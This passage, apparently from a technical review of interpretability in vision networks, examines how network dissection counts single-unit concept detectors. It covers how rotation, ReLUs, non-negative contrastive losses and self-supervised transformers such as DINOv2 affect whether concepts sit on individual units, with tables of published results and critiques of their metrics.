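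To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness, which is the hit rate (the share of butterflies above the threshold) minus the share of all other pictures above it. The highest score of any unit was 0.91, also for Monarch butterflies. That sounds excellent, and they nevertheless report that more than 99% of the pictures above the threshold were not butterflies. Both can be roughly true because the set has 580 other pictures for every butterfly. With a score of 0.91, up to 9% of those could be above the threshold, which is about 52 for each butterfly. (On these figures the share of wrong pictures is at most 98%, slightly below the one reported.)

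They call this share a false-alarm rate, although their methods section defines that term as the share of non-butterflies that pass, which is 9% at most. How bad the unit looks depends heavily on which definition is used. The distinction also matters for the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues presented in 2020. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than that of the butterfly unit. If it was equally good at accepting airplanes and rejecting everything else, then in ImageNet, where 2 classes in 1,000 are airplanes, about 84 other pictures would pass for every airplane that did. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes but is not enough on its own to find them.

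Gale and colleagues also tested units in two deeper architectures that network dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The table gives the number of bus photographs among the 100 that activated each unit most.

| Network | Units labelled "bus" | Highest IoU | Buses in top 100, highest-IoU unit | Buses in top 100, all bus units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
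| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 | 53 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 0 to 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 to 58 |

(Two VGG units tie at 0.15, and the other has 45 buses.) A random choice of 100 pictures would contain 0.3 buses on average, so many of these units do prefer buses. But only 3 of the 49 have buses in more than half of their top 100, and 9 have none. In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU generally have more buses, but IoU is a poor guide in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, where the unit with the highest IoU has no buses in its top 100. Some of the apparent errors may be pictures that contain a bus but have another label, because ImageNet gives each picture only one.

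Gale and colleagues suggest that an object detector should, at some threshold, respond to most pictures of its object and be right more often than wrong. They concede that this choice of standard is partly a matter of terminology. None of the units they examined meets it. Network dissection uses "detector" in a much weaker sense that requires only a small overlap.

The units in these tests all came from networks trained with labels, so the tests don't show whether the critique applies more to one kind of network than the other. The gap means that the labelled networks have more units with a noticeable preference for some object, and usually a stronger preference, but not that those units detect the object reliably. Units labelled "bus" in VGG-16 with an IoU of 0.04 to 0.07 had between 8 and 19 buses in their top 100. The object detectors in the sound and camera-motion networks fall in the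 same IoU range. If they are similar, calling them "sky units" or "car units" overstates how selective they are.

### An experiment that would isolate the objective

Measuring the effect of the objective alone would require training pairs of networks that differ only in their target. Both networks in a pair would have the same architecture and starting weights, and would train on the same images in the same order for the same number of iterations. Batch normalization and dropout would be used in both or in neither. Since many pretext tasks alter the input, the network trained with labels would also need to receive the altered input.

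| Input to both networks | Target without labels | Target with labels |
|---|---|---|
| grey ImageNet pictures | colour of each pixel | class of the picture |
| two patches of an ImageNet picture | relative position | class of the picture |
| video frames | sound group | human label for the clip |

The final layers must differ where the targets have different forms, but everything up to conv5 can be identical. Each set could include a third network trained on the same class labels, shuffled among the pictures. It would have the same loss function and number of classes as the labelled network, but its labels would carry no information about what is in each picture. If it had few object detectors, the form of the classification task could not explain those in the labelled network.

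Each condition would need several training runs from different random weights. The scoring should cover every convolutional layer, use more than one activation threshold, and include hit rates and false alarms on new pictures as well as IoU. People should also name each unit from the pictures that activate it most, to catch concepts missing from Broden.

Owens and colleagues have already trained AudioSet networks that nearly match the last row of the table, one on human labels and others on automatic sound groups. Dissecting those networks would take no new training. If the network trained on human labels also had only a handful of object detectors, the video frames or batch normalization would explain the sound network's low count better than the lack of labels would.

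## How a training objective can place a concept on a single unit

Even in a comparison of perfectly matched networks, a low detector count could mean two things. If a network has no car unit, the concept may be missing, meaning that nothing computed from the layer can recover it. The network may instead represent cars well through a combination of forty units, none of which tracks cars closely enough to pass the cut-off, in which case the concept is distributed. Network dissection scores one unit at a time, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

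Information about a concept can be partly missing from a network. The usual test is a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of all the units' activations to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. On PASCAL objects, the colourization network scored between the ImageNet-trained network and one with no earlier training, so it has a good deal of information about objects but lacks some.

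### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet to test an earlier claim that random combinations of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. If that were true, the rotation would change which concepts have a unit but not how many do. Instead, it removed 80% of the layer's unique detectors, even though it removed no information. A typical original unit had a weight of only about 1/16 in each new unit. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell further as the rotation grew.

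Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can still use a rotated representation. They froze a Places365 AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the layers above it, once with a random rotation in between and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% before retraining to 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. They also repeated the detector count ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. Rotation removed many detectors from both networks. The Places365 network had more to start with and lost more.

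All of these networks had trained on labels, so the experiment shows only that units in a label-trained layer match concepts far better than random directions do. It didn't test pretext-trained layers, where the answer would be most useful. An 80% drop would leave the two longer-trained Places205 networks with detectors for 12 or 13 concepts, close to the count for the egomotion network and somewhat below the counts for the "moving" and sound networks. Judging by these counts alone, a layer from any of those three networks could be a rotated version of a good scene-recognition layer.

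Rotating those three layers requires no new training and would help show whether the absent objects are missing or encoded in combinations of units. If the layers' counts also fell sharply, their units would match concepts better than random directions do, and the absent objects would more likely be missing. If the counts barely changed, the units would be no better than random directions, and each layer could hold many more concepts in combinations of units.

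### Why the loss alone does not favour single units

One might expect labels for objects to push objects onto single units. The mathematics of the loss gives no support for this at the layer that the loss reads. Let $z$ be that layer's activations for one picture, and let $Q$ be a rotation. A linear classifier with weights $W$ computes one score per class, and

$$Wz = (WQ^\top)(Qz)$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. If someone rotates the layer, the weights $WQ^\top$ give exactly the same scores, and therefore the same cross-entropy. The usual penalty on large weights makes no difference either, since a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

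Contrastive learning trains a network to give two views of one picture similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones. It usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and a rotation turns both vectors together:

$$\frac{(Qz)^\top (Qz')}{\lVert Qz\rVert\,\lVert Qz'\rVert} = \frac{z^\top z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove this for any loss that depends only on such similarities or distances between pairs, which covers most contrastive losses. The argument extends to some older pretext tasks. The tracking loss stays the same because it compares distances, and the egomotion loss does too if each movement matrix $M_g$ becomes $QM_gQ^\top$.

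A solution with one unit per concept has exactly the same loss as any rotated copy of it, whether or not the network is trained with labels. If training ends up at a solution with one unit per concept, something other than the loss must favour it.

### An example with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and dogs activate only the first and cars only the second. Rotating the layer's activations by 45 degrees gives the following values.

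| Picture | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The cosine between the dog and the car is zero in both versions. In the rotated version, −0.5 from the first unit cancels 0.5 from the second. A classifier can still recognize cars by subtracting the first unit from the second and multiplying by 0.71, which gives 1 for the car and 0 for the dog. But neither unit alone is a good car detector, because the first responds to dogs and the second responds equally to both.

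A unit can pass network dissection despite some mixing of this kind. The car unit in the Places-trained AlexNet has an IoU of 0.13. If its overlap with cars were split evenly between cars and another equally common object, it would score 0.06 on each and still pass. If the overlap were split three ways, it would score just under 0.04 and fail. The car unit in the sound network has an IoU of 0.063, so even a two-way split would lower it to 0.03. Weak units can therefore disappear from the count after very little mixing.

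### Parts of a network that treat units separately

The loss has no preferred axes, but several other parts of a network act on each unit separately, and rotating the representation changes their effect.

The most obvious constraint that can fix the axes is the ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero. A layer that ends in a ReLU can't output −0.71, so it can't produce the rotated solution in the table. How firmly this fixes the axes depends on the activations. If dogs give (1, 0) and cars give (0, 1), any small rotation makes one of the values negative. But if dogs give (1, 0.5) and cars give (0.5, 1), rotating the layer by up to about 27 degrees either way produces no negative values. The axes are fixed only if some pictures activate one unit and leave the other at exactly zero.

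With a classifier, the network can also get around the ReLU by adding a constant to each unit to make all the rotated values positive, which the classifier then subtracts. The ReLU then does nothing, so the layer loses the nonlinearity that makes a deep network more powerful than a linear one. This makes rotated solutions less likely but still possible. The workaround fails with a cosine loss because adding a constant changes the angles between vectors.

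Max pooling favours the original axes more directly. It keeps each unit's highest activation within a small neighbourhood. For example, one picture might show a dog next to an empty patch, and another a dog next to a car.

| Units | After pooling, dog only | After pooling, dog and car |
|---|---|---|
| original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The two pictures remain different with the original units but become identical with the rotated ones, so no later layer can recover the car. A network that pools this way does better if things it needs to tell apart have separate units. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it works equally well on rotated units.

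The optimizer can matter too. In plain gradient descent, rotating a layer rotates every training step. With Adam, a common alternative, the path of training depends on the axes, because Adam divides each coordinate of a step by that coordinate's recent typical size. In a simplified case, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), while the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

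A network can depend on the axes without having one concept per unit. Batch normalization also rescales each unit separately, yet adding it to the Places205 AlexNet removed many of the detectors. ReLUs and max pooling may explain why a unit ever carries a concept alone, but label-trained and pretext-trained AlexNets both have them, so the difference between the two must come from how the objective interacts with them. Perhaps, as the ReLU example suggests, training on object or scene labels produces features that are exactly zero on most pictures, which would fix the axes, while predicting colours or movements produces features that overlap. Comparing the share of zeros in the two networks' conv5 activations would be an easy first check.

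### What the classes mean

Labels fix the axes of one layer, the output layer. The training target assigns each class its own output coordinate, so rotating the output would ruin the predictions. A network trained on ImageNet labels therefore has an output unit for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

But this is equally true of many pretext tasks, because they are also classification tasks. Rotation prediction, described in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to predict the angle. The table compares it with tasks from the dissection study.

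| Task | Classes | Directions the classifier can use | What members of a class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotation prediction | 4 | 3 | the angle of the picture |
| context prediction | 8 | 7 | the relative position of two patches |
| sound | 30 | 29 | the general character of the sound |
| Places205 labels | 205 | 204 | the type of scene |
| colourization | 313 | 312 | the colour of a pixel |
| ImageNet labels | 1,000 | 999 | the kind of object |

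The third column is one less than the second because adding the same number to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. This column gives the maximum number of combinations of units that can affect the loss, provided the layer has that many units. With eight classes, training doesn't require the last layer before the output to distinguish more than seven directions. The limit is weaker at conv5, which is several layers lower, because a network may need to distinguish hundreds of things there to choose among eight positions.

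The meaning of the classes is more likely to explain the gap than their number. Pictures in an ImageNet class contain the same kind of object but can differ in texture, colour and position, whereas the pixels in a green class of the colourization network may belong to a lawn, a leaf or a bottle. The number of classes can't explain the gap by itself, since the colourization network has more classes than the Places205 network and still has mostly texture detectors.

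In the Places-trained AlexNet, however, most conv5 units respond to objects that help to recognize a scene, not to the scene types the network was trained to classify.

### Learned combinations of units

If pretext-trained networks spread their concepts across more units than label-trained networks do, they should benefit more from combining units. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested this on several label-trained networks and five of the pretext AlexNets from the dissection study: tracking, audio, objectcentric, moving and egomotion.

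Net2Vec used concepts from the Broden dataset for two tasks, segmentation with 682 concepts and classification with 1,189. For segmentation, it thresholded every unit's activation map at its top 0.5%, as in network dissection, and learned one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the maps best matched the concept's outlines. For classification, it averaged each unit's activation over the image and learned weights to predict whether the concept was present, using equal numbers of images with and without it. It then compared each weighted combination with the best single unit. The segmentation task left out scenes and textures, so a network's texture detectors could not help it there.

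Combining units multiplied the pretext networks' scores by five to six and the label-trained networks' scores by two to four. These factors must refer to segmentation, because guessing already gives 50% in the classification task. This is the most direct evidence that pretext networks hold more of their concepts in combinations of units than label-trained networks do, so counting single units understates the pretext networks' concepts by more.

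A large ratio doesn't show that all the concepts are present, because the ratio can be large either when the combination is good or when the best single unit is very bad. As an invented example, suppose combining units raises the average IoU from 0.01 to 0.055 in a pretext network and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a labelled one. The pretext network improves more, by a factor of 5.5 against 3, but its combinations score only about as well as the labelled network's single units. Fong and Vedaldi give the absolute scores only in a chart.

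A combination of units is also more flexible than a single unit in any network, since it fits 256 weights to the outlines instead of choosing one of 256 fixed maps. An untrained AlexNet would be a useful control, because any large improvement from combining its units could not come from learned concepts.

In *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units it takes to represent a concept in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet. They limited each combination to the units with the largest weights and varied the number allowed. Average classification accuracy levelled off at 40 to 50 units. Segmentation of airplanes and sofas kept improving with more units, while segmentation of birds and cows was best with a small number and then got slightly worse, probably from overfitting. Combinations raised the IoU by as much as 0.4 for some concepts, but for others they did worse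 than the best single unit. Most of the concepts that did worse either filled only about 1% of a picture or had too few training examples.

A learned combination of units picks out trains better than the best single unit for "train". When pictures are ranked by how strongly they activate that single unit, the first picture of a train comes 27th. Most of the top pictures for the combination show trains, and the mistakes include buses and a washing machine, which look somewhat similar.

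Some units also respond to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that 13 of the 256 conv5 units had an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. They used a modified version of network dissection, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Unit 66, for example, scores 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it detects the torso of a grazing animal, a coherent concept without a common name. That is a reasonable reading of unit 66, but it is harder to see what unit 32's concepts (pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums) have in common, apart from being flat or watery and often blue-green.

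Concepts are therefore partly distributed even in a network trained on object labels. The difference from pretext networks is one of degree, and it does not seem enormous, judging by the factors of two to four and five to six.

### Changing the loss so that axes matter

Wang and colleagues took a different approach and altered contrastive learning so that rotated solutions no longer work. Their change is tiny. They apply a ReLU to the network's final output before computing similarities:

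$$f_+(x) = \max\big(f(x), 0\big)$$

In the two-unit example, the rotated dog and car had a similarity of zero because a negative product cancelled a positive one. If activations can't be negative, the products can't cancel, so two pictures have a similarity of zero only if no unit is active for both. Pushing different pictures apart therefore forces them to activate different units.

The idea comes from matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Earlier work had shown that one form of contrastive loss amounts to factorizing a table of how often two views come from the same picture. Researchers had known since 1999 that factorizing pictures of faces with only non-negative numbers gives recognizable parts of a face, while allowing negative numbers gives patterns with no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues show that their altered loss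 amounts to factorizing the table of views with only non-negative numbers.

They also prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the units. In that solution, unit $j$ has the activation

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{P(c_j \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c_j)}}$$

where $c_j$ is a hidden class that nobody has labelled, such as a breed of dog. The proof assumes that the two views in a pair are independent draws from the same hidden class, that there are as many units as hidden classes, and that every hidden class has at least one picture that belongs to it alone. The last condition plays the same role as the pictures at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-unit example. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, even the pictures with the fewest active units had two, so the condition holds only approximately.

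In one experiment, they trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with the ReLU and one without, using pairs of different pictures from the same labelled class so that the loss depended on the labels. Activity was concentrated in about ten units with the ReLU, as many as there were classes, while the 50 most active units were all about equally active without it. Since both networks used the same labels, labels alone were not enough to put a class on a unit at this layer without something to break the symmetry.

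For training without labels, Wang and colleagues mainly compared ordinary and non-negative contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One measure estimates how much information a unit has about the picture that the other units lack. With the non-negative method, this score rose from 0.88 to 7.43 for the top unit and from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100. The average over all units hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the benefit is limited to a small part of the layer.

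In another test, they trained a linear probe on only a quarter of the 2,048 output units. They ran it for a different purpose, but it can also measure how distributed the representation is.

| Units kept | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| all 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| 512 at random | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| 512 most active | 66.5 | 68.9 |

The figures are accuracy in per cent. After ordinary training, using a random quarter of the units gives nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer, as one would expect if the information is spread across all the units. After non-negative training, using a random quarter lowers accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but using the most active quarter doesn't lower it at all, so the information is concentrated in particular units.

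The change did not reduce accuracy. Probes that used all the units of the encoder, the main part of the network, scored 69.4% after non-negative training and 68.7% after ordinary training. A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, the more traditional way to encourage zeros, worked much worse. On CIFAR-10 it made only 0.03% of the activations zero, compared with about 70% for the ReLU, and slightly lowered accuracy.

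These results concern the output of the projector, a few extra layers that contrastive methods add for training and usually discard afterwards. The encoder's layers, which people would normally dissect, may still spread concepts across many units. In some runs, 86 of the 512 output units were also inactive on every picture.

### Later versions

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) argue in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* that shared backgrounds limit the method. If a bird and a plane both appear against a blue sky, matching two views of the bird raises the activity of a sky unit, while separating the bird from the plane lowers it. Their solution is a learned gate that can switch off any unit for a given picture.

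They measure semantic consistency, which is the share of the pictures activating a unit that belong to the unit's most common class.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary contrastive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| non-negative | 9.91 | 14.93 |
| non-negative with gate | not compared here | 36.14 |

The figures are percentages. The scores of 1.00 are weak evidence about ordinary contrastive units, because both data sets have 100 classes and any unit that is active on every picture scores exactly 1%, even if its strongest activations are all for one class. The comparison between the two non-negative methods is more informative, though it depends on how the gate is trained. A second version of the gate scored only 11.66 on ImageNet-100, which is worse than having no gate.

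A higher consistency score also doesn't necessarily mean more concept detectors. The gate is meant to suppress features such as sky, which is one of the few objects the old pretext networks had units for. A perfect sky unit would count as an object detector in network dissection, but it would have a poor consistency score because birds, planes and kites all appear against the sky.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied a similar change to CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP's loss has the same symmetry, although its training does rely on human labels, because people wrote the captions. They added a ReLU and made the output 72 times wider, with 55,296 units, of which 0.66% are active for a typical picture. The sparse version's accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary version, but its average accuracy over six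 classification sets was slightly higher. It was somewhat worse at finding the right picture for a caption.

Both the ReLU and the extra units were necessary. In smaller tests, adding only the ReLU reduced accuracy, and when only the extra units were added, they all remained active. A layer with too few units can't represent every concept on its own unit, so training it to do so loses information. This limit may also affect the earlier comparison, since Broden has far more concepts than conv5 has units.

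Qin and colleagues also compared their units with the features of sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite the activations of a finished network as a few active features. They scored each unit or feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another, using the original CLIP to measure similarity. On ImageNet pictures, the ReLU version scored 0.549, higher than two published autoencoders at 0.519 and 0.521, but all three scores are fairly close to the baseline of 0.485 for the data set as a whole.

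Researchers have also combined the two approaches. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds a contrastive loss to a sparse autoencoder, whose features are already non-negative, and reports fewer features that never activate. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) trains a non-negative contrastive layer on top of an already trained CLIP network and finds that a sparse autoencoder on the same network leaves many more features at zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a non-negative network as a test case because it has both units with one meaning and units with several, whereas ordinary contrastive networks have few units with one meaning.

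## Contrastive, self-distilled and masked-image networks since 2020

The pretext networks in the dissection comparison had few object detectors and were also worse than label-trained networks at classifying pictures. They may have had few object detectors because they learned poorly in general, in which case better training without labels could produce more. Such training has improved a lot. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) list how accurately a linear probe on each network recognizes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Among networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, accuracy rises from 60.6% for the first version of MoCo to 75.3% for DINO. A DINO network with a newer architecture reaches 78.2%.

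The newer architecture, the vision transformer (ViT), cuts a picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a vector. One extra vector, the class token, summarizes the whole picture. The common ViT-Base size has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 coordinates, so a layer has 768 units, whose values can be negative.

Few studies of these networks score units as network dissection does. Others look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units, or clusters, which are groups of pictures or patches with similar vectors. Rotating a layer changes its units but not its clusters, which depend only on the distances between vectors. A network could therefore have clusters that people find sensible even if none of its units matches a concept.

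### Three ways to train without labels

The two views in contrastive learning usually come from cropping a picture at random and changing its colours. The network has to pick out the matching view among views of many other pictures. SimCLR and MoCo are well-known examples. If $z$ and $z^+$ are the vectors for two views of one picture, $z_k$ are the vectors for other pictures, $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a fixed constant, the usual loss is

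$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(z,z_k)/\tau}}$$

The contrastive loss is small when two views of the same picture are much more similar to each other than to anything else. The older tracking task is similar, but it compares a patch with only one unrelated patch at a time. Suppose the texture of a view fits 1% of all pictures. With one alternative, texture alone is enough to identify the match in 99% of comparisons. With 4,000 alternatives, about 40 also fit, so a network that uses only texture picks the right one about once in 41 tries. Contrastive training therefore more strongly favors representing whatever else distinguishes a picture, which may or may not be the object in it.

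Self-distillation doesn't need other pictures as alternatives. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, describe how this works in DINO. A program cuts two large crops from a picture, each covering at least 32% of it by default, and eight small ones. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. Training then makes the student's output for one crop $x'$ match the teacher's output for another crop $x$:

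$$L = -\sum_q P_{\text{teacher}}(q \mid x)\, \log P_{\text{student}}(q \mid x')$$

This is the loss of an ordinary classifier, except that nobody decides what the classes $q$ stand for. The two copies could agree perfectly by giving every picture the same output, which is called collapse. DINO prevents this by repeatedly subtracting the teacher's average output. As with labelled classes, the loss by itself doesn't favour single units in the layer below the output.

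Masked-image training hides some of an image's patches and has the network predict them from the rest. MAE (masked autoencoder) predicts the hidden pixels themselves, so its task is a later version of inpainting, with many small holes. In iBOT, a student network instead predicts the vectors that a teacher network computes for the hidden patches from the full image. DINOv2 adds iBOT's task to DINO's, so it combines self-distillation with masking.

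### Single units in DINOv2 and a supervised transformer

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compared single units in DINOv2-Base with those in a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet labels. Their paper is mostly about language models, and the vision test is small. They ran 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures through both networks, took the class token from the last layer, and kept only each unit's sign. They measured how well that sign separated each of 12 broad classes, such as birds or vehicles, from the other pictures.

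Their measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random picture from the class scores higher than a random picture from outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A sign has only two values, so the formula becomes simple. If a unit is positive on a share $p_{\text{in}}$ of the class and on a share $p_{\text{out}}$ of everything else, then

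$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

A unit that is positive on 70% of cats and 30% of other pictures has an AUC of 0.70, the cut-off in this test. For a unit that tends to be negative on the class, the two percentages are reversed.

| Class | Pictures | Best unit, DINOv2 | Best unit, supervised | Units above 0.70, DINOv2 | Units above 0.70, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
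| primate | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 30 | 107 |
| cat | 13 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 26 | 48 |
| insect | 20 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 6 | 36 |
| furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 2 | 6 |
| fish | 16 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 10 | 39 |
| flower | 11 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 9 | 29 |
| musical instrument | 20 | 0.721 | 0.802 | 5 | 14 |
| reptile | 34 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 1 | 12 |
| bird | 38 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 1 | 8 |
| food | 46 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0 | 0 |
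| vehicle | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0 | 8 |

DINOv2 has a unit above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 classes, and the supervised network has one for 11. The best units score similarly, averaging 0.73 in DINOv2 and 0.76 in the supervised network, and DINOv2 is slightly ahead on primates, furniture and food. The networks differ more in how many units exceed 0.70. Summed over the classes, the counts are 90 for DINOv2 and 310 for the supervised network. Nalagatla and colleagues report medians of 5 and 12 units per class, but the counts in their table give medians of 3.5 and 13.

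Some of these units probably passed by chance. With only 11 flower pictures and 768 units, roughly three to nine units whose signs are fairly evenly split would exceed 0.70 even if none had anything to do with flowers. DINOv2 has nine flower units, and its two furniture units are also no more than chance would produce. The primate and cat counts are far too high to be explained by chance, and chance almost never produces a passing unit in a class as large as the birds.

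The cut-off is also lenient. The best primate unit in DINOv2 has an AUC of 0.819, which it would get by being positive on 82% of primates and 18% of everything else. Among the 1,000 pictures, it would pick out about 15 of the 18 primates and about 177 other pictures. Such a unit resembles those that Gale and colleagues criticized, which carry information about a class but can't identify it reliably. But a fixed threshold at zero can also miss a good unit. If a unit is slightly positive on most pictures and strongly positive on dogs, its sign won't separate dogs from other pictures, though a higher threshold might.

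The two networks that Nalagatla and colleagues compare have the same architecture and size but different training data, although the researchers write that only the training objective differs. The supervised network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and DINOv2 trained on a collection of 142 million, which could have helped it. The test favours the supervised network, because the test pictures come from ImageNet and the broad classes are groups of the labels that network had trained on. Nobody has measured either bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

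The choice of layer also matters. One layer earlier, both networks have a unit that scores above 0.70 for each of the 12 classes, and the best unit's score for each class exceeds nearly all those obtained with random groups of pictures. The supervised network's small advantage in the last layer may come partly from that layer's closeness to the labels, since it feeds the classifier's output directly.

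Nalagatla and colleagues combined units to separate animals from everything else, and the gap between DINOv2 and a supervised network depended on the method. Counting the signs of 50 chosen units gave an AUC of 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the supervised network. A logistic regression with a learned weight for every unit gave 0.931 and 0.978. DINOv2 gained much more from the learned weights, which is consistent with more of its information about animals lying in combinations of units.

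They conclude instead that concepts lie along the units, because a more flexible classifier added at most 0.007 to the logistic regression. But logistic regression is a linear probe, so it would do equally well if the layer were rotated. The small gain shows only that a linear combination of units is enough. Testing whether these units match classes better than random directions do would require rotating the layers and repeating the test, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet.

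The gap between 9 and 11 classes can't be compared directly with the older gap between 7 and 81 object detectors, although it looks far smaller. A unit passes the newer test if its sign tends to match pictures of a broad class, even if it doesn't show where the animal is. The test also includes no purely contrastive network and no network trained only on masking.

### Clusters that people can learn

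Naming what a group of pictures has in common is partly subjective. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, avoided naming by asking people to learn a cluster from examples. Each participant saw several pictures from one cluster, then chose which of two new pictures belonged to it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

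The clusters came from two self-supervised networks, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa learns to group pictures as part of its training, while MoCo, a contrastive network, does not, so its vectors were clustered afterwards. The clusters were sorted by purity, the share of a cluster's pictures that belong to its most common ImageNet class. The wrong picture was either a random one from outside the cluster or one from the most similar other cluster. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

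| Purity | SeLa, random | MoCo, random | SeLa, similar | MoCo, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

People scored above 93% against random pictures in 12 of the 14 groups, and 99.0% when the groups were ImageNet classes. They still answered about 94% of the questions correctly for clusters with a purity of 0.4 to 0.5, where at least half of the pictures come from outside the most common class. The pictures within such a cluster evidently share something that people can see and ImageNet's labels don't capture. A score based on agreement with existing labels, as in network dissection, would underrate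 these clusters.

Random alternatives make the task easy, however. Someone who has seen ten pictures of birds on branches can reject a picture of a bus without understanding what defines the cluster. With similar alternatives, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, and in the least pure clusters it was barely better than guessing. People also agreed with one another much less. The networks may be separating images by differences that people can't see, or splitting one sensible group into two arbitrary halves.

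The test lacks baselines that would help decide between these. Laina and colleagues didn't run it with similar pictures on ImageNet's classes, where learning the difference between two related dog breeds from a few examples would presumably be hard too. They also didn't run it on clusters from a label-trained network. So the results show that people can learn many clusters formed without labels, but not whether labels produce better ones.

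### Clusters predicted from human concepts

The 2022 study by Laina and colleagues includes supervised networks. Its method, quantized reverse probing, predicts the cluster of a network's vector from a list of concepts, whereas the usual linear probe predicts a concept from the vector.

The procedure starts by sorting a network's vectors for ImageNet pictures into 1,000 clusters with k-means. Each picture also gets a long list of concepts: its ImageNet label, plus the objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and other properties that separately trained classifiers find in it. A linear model then learns to predict the cluster from the list. If $C$ is the cluster and $Y$ is the list, the information they share is

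$$I(C;Y) = H(C) - H(C \mid Y)$$

Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the cluster before one knows the concepts, and $H(C \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The linear model's loss on new pictures estimates $H(C \mid Y)$. This loss can only overestimate it, so the resulting estimate of the information is a lower bound.

Suppose a network sorts drawings into four equally common clusters, one each for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The uncertainty about which cluster a drawing belongs to is two bits. Knowing the shape removes one bit and knowing the colour removes the other, so the clusters match the concepts perfectly. A linear probe could miss this match. If the clusters lie at the corners of a square, with the two red ones diagonally opposite each other, no straight line separates red from blue, and a probe for red does no better than guessing.

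The table shows some of the scores, rescaled so that 100 means that the concepts fully determine the cluster.

| Network | Architecture | Linear probe accuracy | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, version 1 | ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| SimCLR, longest training | ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| MoCo, version 2, 800 epochs | ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 69.0 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| MoCo, version 3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
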